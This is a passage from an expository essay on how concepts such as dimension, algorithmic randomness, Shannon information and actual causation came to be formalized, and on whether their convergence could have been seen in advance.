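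Multiple discovery would have given little advance sign that dimension was ripe for formalization, because Urysohn and Menger reached their definition eight years after Brouwer published his, and all three worked in a tradition that included Poincaré. Brouwer later protested that Menger's 1928 book presented Menger as the founder of the theory, Brouwer as a forerunner alongside Euclid, and Urysohn as a successor.

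Examples that separate rival accounts can appear long before a definition. Cantor found his matching 36 years before Brouwer's definition and 44 years before Urysohn and Menger's, and an observer in 1877 could not have told how long the wait would be. Such examples can also be false positives, since philosophers have collected many for actual causation without agreeing on a definition.

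## Randomness, 1919 to 1973: rival accounts that turned out equivalent

Cantor's and Peano's examples showed that some informal accounts of dimension were wrong. Three informal accounts of randomness, by contrast, seemed to concern different things but turned out to describe the same sequences.

The accounts all try to explain the same puzzle. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the results 0101010101 and 1101000110 each have a probability of 1 in 1,024, yet only the first looks suspicious. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, quote Pierre-Simon Laplace's answer for a hundred heads in a row. He thought such a run seems extraordinary because irregular series vastly outnumber those with an obvious order. But he did not define order, and it can be hard to see. *An introduction to (algorithmic) randomness* (2018)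 gives a string that has no apparent pattern but is the start of π in binary.

One account of randomness is unpredictability, meaning that no betting system makes money on a sequence. Another is incompressibility, meaning that the sequence has no description much shorter than itself. The last is typicality, meaning that the sequence has no property that a fair coin has probability zero of producing.

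### Von Mises's collectives

In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should study random sequences, much as geometry studies lines and planes. He called these sequences collectives. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen give his two axioms for coin tossing in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*.

1. As the tosses go on forever, the proportion of heads tends to a limit.
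2. The limit is the same in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out.

A selection rule, such as "every second toss" or "each toss that follows a head", determines whether to include a toss using only the results before it. The endless sequence 010101… is not a collective, because taking every second toss gives only 1s. Von Mises believed that experience supported his second axiom, since thousands of people had invented systems for beating casinos and all had failed in the long run.

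Von Mises did not say exactly what counts as a rule. If every rule counts, no sequence whose frequency of 1s has a limit strictly between 0 and 1 is a collective. For any such sequence there is a list of the positions of its 1s, and the rule "select the positions on this list" picks out only 1s.

Arthur Copeland in 1928, Hans Reichenbach in 1932 and Karl Popper in 1935 suggested much narrower classes of rules, which select the tosses that come right after a fixed pattern, such as 110. Their three definitions turned out to be equivalent. But an algorithm can construct a sequence that satisfies them, and von Mises refused to call a predictable sequence random. Anyone who took the equivalence as a sign that randomness was ripe for formalization would therefore have chosen the wrong definition.

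Popper presented his ideas in February 1935 at Karl Menger's seminar in Vienna, where Abraham Wald responded by proposing to allow any countable collection of rules. A collection is countable if its members can be put in a list, as can all the rules expressible in a particular system of arithmetic. Wald proved that collectives exist for every such collection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* gives a short proof. For each rule, the sequences in which it reveals a bias form a set of probability zero, and the union of countably many such sets also has probability zero.

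Wald also showed how to construct a collective from the rules. Suppose the only rule is "select each toss that follows a 1". As we write the sequence, we sort the tosses into those the rule selects and those it doesn't, and make each group alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. The first toss follows nothing, so it starts the unselected group with a 1. The second follows a 1, so it starts the selected group with a 1. The third also follows a 1, so it is the next selected toss and must be a 0. Continuing this way gives 11001100…, where half of all tosses and half of the selected tosses are 1s. With more rules, there is a group for each combination of rules that might select a toss.

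### What Ville's counterexample broke

In 11001100… the 1s never fall behind the 0s, because each group starts with a 1 and then alternates. Jean Ville, a French student who was at the seminar when Popper and Wald spoke, saw that this kind of defect was unavoidable. He announced his objection in 1936 and proved it in his 1939 thesis. *Randomness* (2015) states his theorem this way: for any countable collection of selection rules, there is a sequence that satisfies von Mises's axioms with limit 1/2, but in which 1s make up at least half of every initial stretch. A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence, because the proportion of heads keeps swinging above and below one half.

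Ville's theorem showed that no countable collection of selection rules can exclude every special property, but it did not show that collectives were contradictory. The rules can miss a persistent lead of 1s over 0s. If the lead kept returning to some lowest value, a rule could eventually select the tosses just after each return, which would all be 1s. If the collection contains such rules, the lead must therefore grow without limit, but it can grow too slowly to affect the proportions. With a lead of 100 after a million tosses, for example, 50.005% of the tosses are 1s. Yet a gambler who bet one unit on 1 every time would have won 100 units by then, and his winnings would eventually exceed any amount without his ever going into debt.

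Ville therefore replaced selection rules with betting strategies. A gambler starts with some money, bets any part of it on the next toss at even odds, and never borrows. If *m*(*x*) is the gambler's money after the results *x*, then

*m*(*x*) = ½[*m*(*x*0) + *m*(*x*1)],

where *x*0 and *x*1 are the results *x* followed by a 0 or a 1. A gambler with 8 units who bets 2 will have 10 or 6, which average 8. Ville called a function that satisfies this equation a martingale. He proved that for every property with probability zero, some martingale grows without limit on all the sequences that have it. Conversely, each martingale grows without limit only on a set of sequences with probability zero.

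This result connected unpredictability with typicality, but it did not yet define a random sequence. Any single infinite sequence has probability zero, so some strategy beats it, namely one that happens to bet correctly every time. A definition of randomness therefore had to specify which strategies count.

Few people understood what Ville had done. Maurice Fréchet presented the work at the 1937 Geneva conference, and von Mises admitted he did not understand it. Wald protested that critics who had attacked collectives for excluding some sequences were now attacking them for not excluding enough. In 1964 the probabilist Paul Lévy wrote that he had never quite understood Ville's definition of a martingale.

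Alonzo Church made Wald's proposal precise in 1940 by allowing exactly the computable selection rules. This class is natural and countable, and no program can produce a collective in Church's sense. But Ville's theorem applies to any countable class of rules, so Church's definition had the same defect. Bienvenu and Shen point out that Church could have used computable martingales instead, but think he probably did not realize how important they were.

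By then, most probabilists preferred Kolmogorov's axioms, which don't require anyone to say whether an individual sequence is random. Even philosophers had forgotten Ville's version of collectives by the 1950s. When the Paris Faculty of Sciences gave Ville a chair in 1959, the supporting report praised his thesis for helping to put the foundations of measure theory in order.

### Description length

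Incompressibility became a mathematical idea only in the 1960s, by which time many mathematicians had written computer programs. The description length of a string, now usually called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print 50,000 ones, but a program that prints the results of 50,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to contain most of them.

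Several people found this measure for different reasons. Ray Solomonoff, whose first reports date from 1960 and 1962, wanted to predict the next term of a sequence from the simplest program that fits the earlier ones. Kolmogorov wanted to explain why probability theory applies to real, finite series of trials, and published his definition in 1965. Gregory Chaitin wrote a school essay in 1962 about randomness as the absence of a short description, and submitted a full definition in 1965. Leonid Levin, then a schoolboy in Kiev, tried a similar definition in 1963–64 but could not make it independent of the formal system he used.

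Levin's difficulty was serious, because a string may have a short program in one language and a long one in another. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov each proved that for suitable languages the difference is limited. Franklin and Porter (2020), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, show how to construct such a language. They number all the machines that turn one string of 0s and 1s into another, and define a language *U* whose programs begin with *e* 1s and a 0. *U* then runs machine number *e* on the rest of the program. If machine 40 produces a string from a program of *p* digits, *U* produces the same string from *p* + 41 digits. So *U*'s shortest program for any string is at most 41 digits longer than machine 40's.

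Any other universal language *V* is itself one of the numbered machines, so *U*'s description lengths exceed *V*'s by at most a constant. The reverse holds by the same argument. Changing the language therefore changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, which is an invariance result.

Counting programs supports Laplace's remark about ordered series. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 digits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of length *n* can be shortened by more than 10 digits. But the result does not settle the puzzle about ten tosses, because a constant of 1,000 digits is negligible for a string of a million digits but much larger than a string of ten. Someone could choose a language in which 1101000110 has a one-digit program.

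### Martin-Löf's tests

Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who spent 1964–65 in Moscow, turned to infinite sequences to get rid of these arbitrary constants. He found that no sequence satisfies the obvious definition, which calls a sequence random if, for some fixed *c*, none of its initial stretches can be shortened by more than *c* digits.

For example, if a sequence begins 1011011001, which is 729 in binary, anyone given only the next 729 digits can count them and recover the first ten. A fixed program can therefore produce the first 739 digits from those 729. The same method saves more digits with a longer beginning, so the savings have no limit.

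Martin-Löf then started again from the idea of typicality. Under his definition, published in 1966, a sequence is random if it avoids every set that an algorithm can show to have probability zero. He restricted the definition to these sets because no sequence can avoid every set of probability zero: the set containing only that sequence has probability zero.

His tests work like significance tests in statistics. For each level *i* = 1, 2, 3, …, a program lists finite strings, and the probability that a sequence begins with one of the strings listed for level *i* is at most 2⁻ⁱ. A sequence fails the test if it begins with a listed string at every level. For example, level *i* of one test lists only the alternating string of length *i* that starts with 0. The sequence 010101… fails this test, and every other sequence passes it. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes all such tests.

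Since there are only countably many programs, a fair coin produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability one. Martin-Löf also constructed a universal test that every non-random sequence fails. His random sequences obey the law of large numbers and the law that Ville's examples broke, so the proportion of 1s in them swings above and below one half.

### The theorems that joined the accounts

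Claus-Peter Schnorr, a German mathematician who learned of Martin-Löf's work through lecture notes from Erlangen, connected the tests with betting around 1970. He proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no lower semicomputable martingale grows without limit on it. A martingale is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below with ever larger numbers, even if there is no way to compute how close the approximations are. One direction of the proof uses the fact that a gambler who starts with one unit has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁱ of ever reaching 2ⁱ units, so the sequences on which this happens can form level *i* of a test.

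The link with description length required a change in how to measure it. The trick with 729 digits works because the length of a program carries information in addition to its digits. Levin and Chaitin independently removed this advantage by requiring programs to be self-delimiting, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. A program then has to show where it ends, which uses up digits. If *K* is description length measured with such programs, a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is some *c* such that

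*K*(first *n* digits) ≥ *n* − *c* for every *n*.

Schnorr had already proved a version of this result in 1972 with a different modified measure, and Levin independently proved essentially the same result in 1973. The proof converts between short programs and tests. The probability that a sequence begins with a string that can be shortened by more than *i* digits is below 2⁻ⁱ, so these strings can form level *i* of a test. Conversely, the strings listed in a test have such a small total probability that there are enough short programs to give one to each.

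### Schnorr's objection and the other definitions

Schnorr thought Martin-Löf's definition, which he had helped to support, was too strict. He saw no good reason to approximate a gambler's money from below but not from above. He also pointed out that a gambler's winnings might grow without limit but so slowly that nobody could detect it. He called Martin-Löf's sequences "hyperrandom" and proposed two weaker definitions. He proved that some sequences defeat every computable martingale without being Martin-Löf random, so the choice of definition matters.

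Researchers have since added many others. In the table, each definition admits more sequences than the one above it.

| Notion | A sequence is random if |
|---|---|
| 2-randomness | it passes all of Martin-Löf's tests, even when the testing program can look up which programs eventually stop |
| Martin-Löf randomness | it passes all of Martin-Löf's tests |
| Computable randomness | no computable martingale grows without limit on it |
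| Schnorr randomness | no computable martingale grows without limit on it at a rate with a computable lower bound |
| Kurtz randomness | it begins with a listed string whenever a program lists strings that a fair coin produces with probability one |

Franklin and Porter describe Martin-Löf's definition as robust because definitions with very different motivations are equivalent to it, but they note that changing a technical detail often gives a different class of sequences. By contrast, changes to the design of a Turing machine usually leave the class of computable functions the same. Franklin and Porter also concede that one can reasonably deny that Kurtz randomness is a kind of randomness.

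The equivalence theorems do not settle which definition is right, because other definitions have similar theorems. Steven Kautz proved that 2-randomness also has equivalent versions based on tests, betting and description length, as do still stronger notions. The three accounts agree once the computing power available to the tester, the gambler and the programmer is fixed, but their agreement doesn't determine how much power that should be.

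Delahaye (2011), in *The Martin-Löf Thesis*, says that computability theory has identified the mathematical notion of a random sequence. The name suggests a counterpart to the Church-Turing thesis. Christopher Porter rejects such claims in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), and thinks we should not judge a definition of randomness by whether it captures an intuitive conception. In *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness* (2012), he had distinguished two roles for such definitions, solving problems within a particular theory of probability and picking out sequences that exemplify certain properties. Different definitions may suit different roles, so Porter's position fits the variety in the table better than Delahaye's. Computability has also faced no objection as damaging as Schnorr's, since nobody has given a convincing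 reason to prefer a smaller class of functions.

### How early the convergence was visible

By 1940 mathematicians had sets of measure zero, computable functions and Ville's theorem, which were all they needed to state Martin-Löf's definition. Wald had come close in 1938, when he answered Ville's objection by adding special selection rules. Each rule selects infinitely many tosses only from a set of sequences with probability zero. A random sequence would be one from which each of these rules selects only finitely many tosses. Bienvenu and colleagues observe that if the special rules are the computable ones, the result is exactly Martin-Löf randomness. As far as they know, nobody pursued the idea.

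So two of the accounts had been linked in print 27 years before Martin-Löf's definition. The link was little use as a sign, because almost nobody noticed it and the subject would have looked abandoned to an observer in 1955. It also did not lead directly to the later work. Martin-Löf read the older literature on collectives only after making his own first contributions, and Schnorr learned about martingales without reading Ville's book.

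It was easier to see the third account coming, at least in Moscow. In a paper submitted in 1963, Kolmogorov suggested that in a large finite collection, frequencies could stay nearly the same under every sufficiently simple selection rule, and that a full treatment would need a measure of an algorithm's complexity. This connected von Mises's idea with description length three years before Martin-Löf published his definition. But the most direct attempt to extend description length to infinite sequences failed, so Martin-Löf had to turn to typicality instead. Until Schnorr and Levin proved their theorems, nobody could have known that all three accounts would agree exactly.

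## Information, 1924 to 1948: engineering demand and a uniqueness theorem

Most probabilists could work without a definition of a random sequence, but telegraph and telephone engineers needed to know how much a line could carry. *A History of the Theory of Information* (Cherry, 1951) describes how the growth of telegraphy and telephony created a need for "economy", which led engineers to devise ways of compressing signals.

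A telegraph transmitter sends a message as a series of electrical pulses. Every line passes only a limited range of frequencies, called its bandwidth, so pulses that follow each other too quickly blur together. Noise, or random disturbance on the line, limits how many pulse strengths the receiver can tell apart. Engineers could measure bandwidth and noise, but they had no agreed unit for the amount of information a line carried.

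### Hartley's logarithm

Harry Nyquist, who worked for the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, described the engineer's problem in *Certain factors affecting telegraph speed* (1924) as sending "the maximum amount of intelligence using a given frequency range". By the speed of intelligence he meant the number of characters sent in a given time. A textbook passage quoted in *(Textbook error?) Nyquist's relation* (2019) gives his result as *W* = *K* log *m*, where *W* is the speed, *m* is the number of current values available and *K* is a constant. Going from two current values to four doubles the speed, because one four-valued pulse can replace two two-valued pulses.

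Ralph Hartley of Bell Laboratories turned this relation into a general measure in *Transmission of Information* (1928). He called information "a very elastic term" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*) and began by describing communication as a series of selections. His example was the sentence "Apples are red". Someone who hears "apples" can rule out pears and every other fruit, and "red" then rules out green and yellow.

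A sender who selects *n* times from *s* symbols can produce *s*ⁿ different sequences. Hartley considered using this number as his measure of information but rejected it. *Quantitative Expression for Information* (2010) reprints his reasons. Under that measure, each selection would add more information than the one before, yet a second ten-word message is no harder to send by telegraph than the first. He wanted a measure "of practical engineering value", so he made information proportional to the number of selections.

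He also required two systems to transmit equal amounts whenever they allow equal numbers of sequences. The Baudot printing telegraph, for example, sends each character as five two-valued pulses, which allow 2⁵ = 32 characters. One selection from 32 characters must therefore count the same as five selections from two pulses. A logarithm meets this requirement for every number of symbols, so Hartley's measure is

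*H* = *n* log *s*.

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is now called a bit, and a Baudot character contains five bits.

Hartley treated every sequence as equally available in his formula. He knew that some letters occur more often than others, but he treated this only as a restriction on the operator, who has to avoid using the long codes too often. He also set aside whether words fit together to make sense, since a telephone line would carry nonsense equally well. He saw that distortion makes similar signals hard to tell apart, and that a telephone wave therefore carries only a finite amount of information. But he had no formula for how many signals a receiver can distinguish at a given level of noise.

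### Three requirements and one formula

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, added both missing parts. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he named Nyquist's and Hartley's papers as the basis for his own. He modeled a message source as a random process that chooses each symbol with probabilities that may depend on the symbols before it. In English, for example, E is more common than Q, and TH is more common than XP. Telegraph codes already made some use of letter frequencies by representing E with a single dot.

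Shannon then looked for a measure *H* of how uncertain we are about an outcome when we know only the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. He thought it reasonable to require three properties of it.

1. *H* changes continuously with the probabilities.
2. If all *n* outcomes are equally likely, *H* increases with *n*.
3. If we break a choice down into two successive choices, the original *H* is the weighted sum of the separate values of *H*.

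His uniqueness theorem states that the only measure with all three properties is

*H* = −*K*(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ),

where *K* is a positive constant that only sets the unit. He called this quantity entropy, because physicists already used the same expression in statistical mechanics. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, traces the connection to Ludwig Boltzmann's remark in 1894 that entropy is related to missing information about a physical system.

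Shannon illustrated the third requirement with outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Instead of choosing among all three at once, we can first choose between the first outcome and the other two, which is an even choice worth 1 bit. Half the time we then have to choose between the remaining outcomes, whose probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. That choice is worth 0.918 bits. The third requirement therefore gives

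*H*(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = 1 + 1/2 × 0.918 = 1.459 bits.

The same requirement shows why the formula has to contain logarithms. A choice among eight equally likely outcomes breaks down into three even two-way choices, so its *H* is three times that of one such choice. As in Hartley's case, this leads to log *n* for *n* equally likely outcomes. Unequal probabilities can be handled by grouping equally likely outcomes. For example, sorting the six faces of a die into groups of three, two and one gives the groups probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The whole roll is worth log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, and finding the face within its group is worth 1/2 × log₂ 3 + 1/3 × log₂ 2 = 1.126 bits on average. That leaves 1.459 bits for the choice of group. This method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to the rest.

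### The coding theorems

Shannon wrote that the uniqueness theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and served mainly to make his definitions plausible. He thought their real justification lay in their implications, above all two theorems about codes.

The first theorem concerns a line without noise. Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Hartley's measure gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits per letter, and a code that uses two binary digits for every letter matches it. But the entropy is only 1.75 bits per letter, and Shannon gave a code that reaches it by writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. This code uses 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.75 digits per letter on average, and the receiver can always tell where a letter ends because no codeword is the beginning of another.

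Shannon proved that for any source of the kind he studied, coding long stretches of text together can bring the average number of binary digits per symbol as close to the entropy as desired. No code that lets the receiver recover the message can average fewer digits per symbol than the entropy. This is because a source with entropy *H* produces, with probability close to one, one of about 2ᴴᴺ messages of length *N*, and numbering these takes about *HN* binary digits. Entropy is a property of the source, unlike description length, which measures the information in a single string.

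For the second theorem, Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, with noise changing one digit in 100. The line loses more than the 10 wrong digits a second because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. The uncertainty about whether a received digit is correct is *H*(0.99, 0.01) = 0.081 bits, so the line loses 81 bits a second and transmits 919. Subtracting only the wrong digits would give 990, but by the same method a line that got half its digits wrong would transmit 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin. Shannon also proved that someone who could see both ends of the line would need to send about 81 bits a second of extra data to correct nearly all the errors.

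The maximum of this rate over all possible sources is the line's capacity. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, suitable codes make errors as rare as anyone likes, and that this is impossible above capacity. The result is surprising because one would expect to need more and more repetition to make errors rarer, which would push the rate toward zero. He did not show how to build practical codes that approach the limit. I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology* reports that engineers first came close to it in 1991.

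### Relaxing a requirement

In 1961 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied what happens if the third requirement is weaker. Suppose the values of *H* only have to add up when the two choices are independent, such as two separate coin tosses. A whole family of measures then qualifies, one for each positive number α other than 1:

*H*_α = log₂(*p*₁^α + *p*₂^α + … + *p*ₙ^α) / (1 − α).

For the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, Rényi's measure with α = 2 gives 1.363 bits. Breaking the choice into two stages gives 1 + 1/2 × 0.848 = 1.424 bits, so this measure violates Shannon's third requirement. As α approaches 1, Rényi's measure approaches Shannon's 1.459. As α approaches 0, it approaches log₂ 3 = 1.585, which is Hartley's measure. Hartley's measure also violates the third requirement, since two stages give 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5.

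Other members of the family are useful for other purposes. In the limit as α goes to infinity, the measure depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome, which for a password is the best chance of guessing it in one try.

Shannon's uniqueness theorem shows that anyone who accepts his three requirements must use entropy as the measure of uncertainty, with only the unit left to choose. It does not show that everyone who wants to measure uncertainty must accept the requirements, but the coding theorems give a reason to accept them when the purpose is to measure how many digits messages need. If a sender needs extra digits only half the time, those digits add half their number to the average length of a code, so the average length obeys the weighted sum in the third requirement. In Carnap's terms, the requirements help to show that entropy is similar to the informal notion of uncertainty,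 and the coding theorems show that it is fruitful.

### How many people found the capacity formula

The result that engineers adopted first was a formula for one kind of noisy line. As MathWorld's *Shannon-Hartley Theorem* states it, a line of bandwidth *B* with signal power *S* and noise power *N* has a capacity of

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second.

The line can carry 2*B* independent pulses a second, and the receiver can distinguish roughly √(1 + *S*/*N*) pulse strengths. With a bandwidth *B* of 3,000 hertz and a signal power *S* 1,000 times the noise power *N*, there are 6,000 pulses a second and about 32 strengths, or 5 bits per pulse. The capacity is therefore about 30,000 bits a second.

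Shannon acknowledged that others had independently developed similar formulas. In *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, Rioul and Magossi (2014) found that most of this work contained a different formula from Shannon's. The table summarizes the main cases they describe.

| Author | When the work appeared | How the result was reached | Links with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacques Laplume | April 1948 | counting distinguishable levels | none reported |
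| Stanford Goldman | May 1948 | counting levels | first learned of the formula from Tuller |
| C. W. Earp | June 1948 | counting levels | said he wrote the original version in October 1946 |
| William Tuller | thesis in June 1948, article in 1949 | counting levels | knew from spring 1946 that Shannon was working on the subject, but not the details |
| André Clavier | December 1948 | counting levels | spoke at the same meeting as Shannon in November 1947 |
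| Norbert Wiener | 1948 | entropy and probability | used a suggestion from John von Neumann |

The engineers who counted levels assumed the receiver can distinguish two pulses if they differ by at least the size of the noise. This assumption gives log₂(1 + *a*) bits per pulse, where *a* is the ratio of the signal's amplitude to the noise's. Clavier presented the formula as an extension of Hartley's work in *Evaluation of transmission efficiency according to Hartley's expression of information content* (1948). But Hartley had not published this formula, and Rioul and Magossi suggest naming it after Tuller.

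Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so Shannon's formula gives ½ log₂(1 + *a*²) bits per pulse, where *a* is the ratio of root-mean-square amplitudes (the square roots of average power). For *a* = 10, counting levels gives 3.46 bits and Shannon's formula gives 3.33. For *a* = 1, they give 1 bit and half a bit, respectively.

Rioul and Magossi show that the two formulas agree exactly even though they assume different kinds of noise. Suppose a transmitter uses *M* equally likely, evenly spaced levels, and the noise is equally likely to take any value in a range as wide as the gap between levels. The signal then has *M*² − 1 times the power of the noise. Shannon's formula gives ½ log₂ *M*² = log₂ *M* bits, the same result as the formula that counts levels.

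Shannon assumed that noise follows a bell curve, so it occasionally exceeds any fixed limit. Neighbouring signal levels therefore always overlap a little, and counting them cannot show that nearly error-free transmission is possible. Wiener derived the same formula as Shannon but did not base his definition of information on a precise communication problem.

Historians disagree about whether the time was ripe. Robert McEliece thinks that hindsight doesn't show it was ripe for information theory, because Shannon's results surprised even specialists. Lars Lundheim calls the capacity formula a concept "whose time had come". They can both be right, since McEliece is judging the whole theory and Lundheim a single formula. Several people were close to the formula, but only Shannon's derivation included his theorem about codes for noisy lines.

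Shannon credited Robert Fano with independently finding substantially the same method of coding for noiseless lines as one of Shannon's own. The method lists the messages in order of probability, splits them into two groups of nearly equal probability, assigns 0 to one group and 1 to the other, and repeats this within each group. In *The Transmission of Information* (1949), Fano also derived the average information per selection, starting from a choice between two equally likely alternatives.

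### Setting meaning aside

Hartley remarked that a single "yes" or "no" after a long discussion can be extraordinarily significant, but he excluded such effects because he wanted a measure independent of psychology. Shannon went further and called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telephone system has to work for every message people might send. Entropy therefore assigns the same amount of information to equally probable messages, whether they are true or false. Weaver placed Shannon's results at "Level A", the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately, and treated the transmission of meaning as a separate problem.

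This narrowing made the problem easier to solve, but many people outside engineering wanted a theory of meaning. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that impatient scientists were applying Shannon's theory in fields where "information" referred to a message's meaning. In 1952 he and Carnap proposed a separate theory of semantic information, in which a statement is more informative the more possibilities it excludes.

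For example, Ann and Bob may each be at home or out, which gives four possibilities. If all four have equal weight, "Ann and Bob are both at home" leaves one open and contains log₂ 4 = 2 bits. "At least one of them is at home" leaves three open and contains log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. A contradiction leaves none open, so its information is infinite. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result because a contradiction asserts too much to be true, but many readers have found it hard to believe that a contradiction is the most informative statement.

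The numbers also depend on how much weight each possibility gets, and Carnap had described infinitely many ways to assign weights. Engineers can test a theory of transmission by counting digits and errors, but Bar-Hillel and Carnap had no comparable test for choosing the weights. Their theory was never as widely accepted as Shannon's.

### What was visible in the 1920s

In 1924, 24 years before Shannon's paper, an observer could have seen a practical demand with a measurable target. Companies wanted to send more characters per second over a given range of frequencies, and they could test proposals against that goal. Hartley used this test in 1928 to reject *s*ⁿ as a measure of information. Hilbert's call for axioms of probability came with no such test.

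The demand would have been a poor guide to timing, though, because telegraph operators had wanted speed since the nineteenth century. It was also incomplete in the 1920s. Hartley's measure was good enough for comparing codes with equally available symbols, and an observer in 1928 could reasonably have thought the problem was solved. According to the information theorist Sergio Verdú, whom Rioul and Magossi quote, various researchers had recognized by 1948 that they needed a theory relating speed, reliability, bandwidth and noise. The rival derivations would have given little earlier warning, since the first evidence of them dates from 1946 and most appeared in the same year as Shannon's paper.

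The contrast with semantic information suggests that demand is a better sign when people can measure whether a proposal meets it. But this is a single comparison, made after the outcome was known. Feasible computation also had a measurable target, the number of steps a method takes, and computer scientists adopted polynomial time without agreeing that it captures what "feasible" means.

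## Actual causation: many examples and no agreed definition

Actual causation is a relation between particular events, as in "the faulty brakes caused the accident", whereas general causation concerns what tends to produce what, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". Measurement could settle disputes about telephone lines, but it can't settle disputes about actual causation, because people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about the cause.

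Courts often need to know what actually caused a harm. *Causes and Explanations* (Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, 2001) describes two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down before fire B arrives, and many juries would call fire A the actual cause even though fire B would have destroyed the house anyway. Halpern and Pearl also wanted a definition for AI programs that diagnose faults or explain events.

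### Two throwers and one bottle

Under the usual legal test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. David Hume gave a similar definition in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis developed the idea into a theory in 1973.

The test fails in a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. Yet her throw clearly seems to be a cause.

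Halpern and Pearl analysed such cases with structural equations, which social scientists had used since the geneticist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and it works in one direction only. To find out what would happen if someone intervened on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations alone. The equations for the bottle are:

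- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

In the 2001 definition, an event is a cause of an outcome if both happened and some contingency, meaning a set of imagined changes to other variables, passes two tests. The first test, necessity, is that under the contingency the outcome does not happen without the event. The second, sufficiency, is that under the same contingency the outcome does happen with the event, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. A further clause excludes irrelevant additions, so "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of a fire.

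The table shows the calculation, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| Situation | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws, and his rock is reset to a miss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

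For Suzy, the contingency is that Billy does not throw. The bottle then shatters if she throws and stays whole if she doesn't. Resetting the other variables to their actual values changes nothing, because her rock did hit and Billy's did miss. Her throw is therefore a cause.

For Billy, the matching contingency is that Suzy does not throw. It passes the necessity test but fails the sufficiency test, because Billy's rock actually missed, and once we reset it to a miss, the bottle stays intact even though he throws. No other contingency makes his throw a cause. Whether the bottle breaks can depend on his throw only if Suzy's rock misses, and with his own rock also reset to a miss, nothing hits the bottle.

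This answer depends on including the two variables for hits. If the model contains only the throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and both throws are causes.

### Three versions in fourteen years

In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the 2001 definition got wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. Loading B's gun clearly didn't cause the death. But under the contingency that B shoots and C doesn't, the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives otherwise, so A's act counts as a cause under the definition.

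The journal version of *Causes and Explanations* (2005) fixed this by strengthening the sufficiency test, so that the outcome must still happen if we make only some of the changes in the contingency. If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's act fails the test. The stronger test also meant that a cause was no longer always a single event, as it had been under the 2001 definition. Halpern and Pearl claimed otherwise in 2005, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed that their claim was false.

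Several cases led to the third version, which Halpern (2015) presented in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

- *The antidote.* An assassin decides not to poison Victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote, and Victim survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, but it counts as a cause under the contingency that the assassin did use the poison.
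- *The lamp.* A lamp is on when at least two of three switches are in the same position, out of three possible positions. Switches B and C match and A does not. A's position still counts as a cause, because B could have been moved to match A instead of C.
- *The election.* One candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. If we add a third candidate who gets no votes, the two people who voted for the loser become causes of the winner's victory. The contingency is that eight of the winner's supporters switch to the third candidate, which leaves the winner only one vote ahead. If one of the loser's voters then switches too, the result is a tie.

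All three wrong answers depend on setting some other variable to a value it never had. The 2015 definition allows variables to be frozen only at their actual values. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if Billy's rock is frozen as a miss, the bottle survives when she doesn't throw. Billy's throw is no longer counted as a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does.

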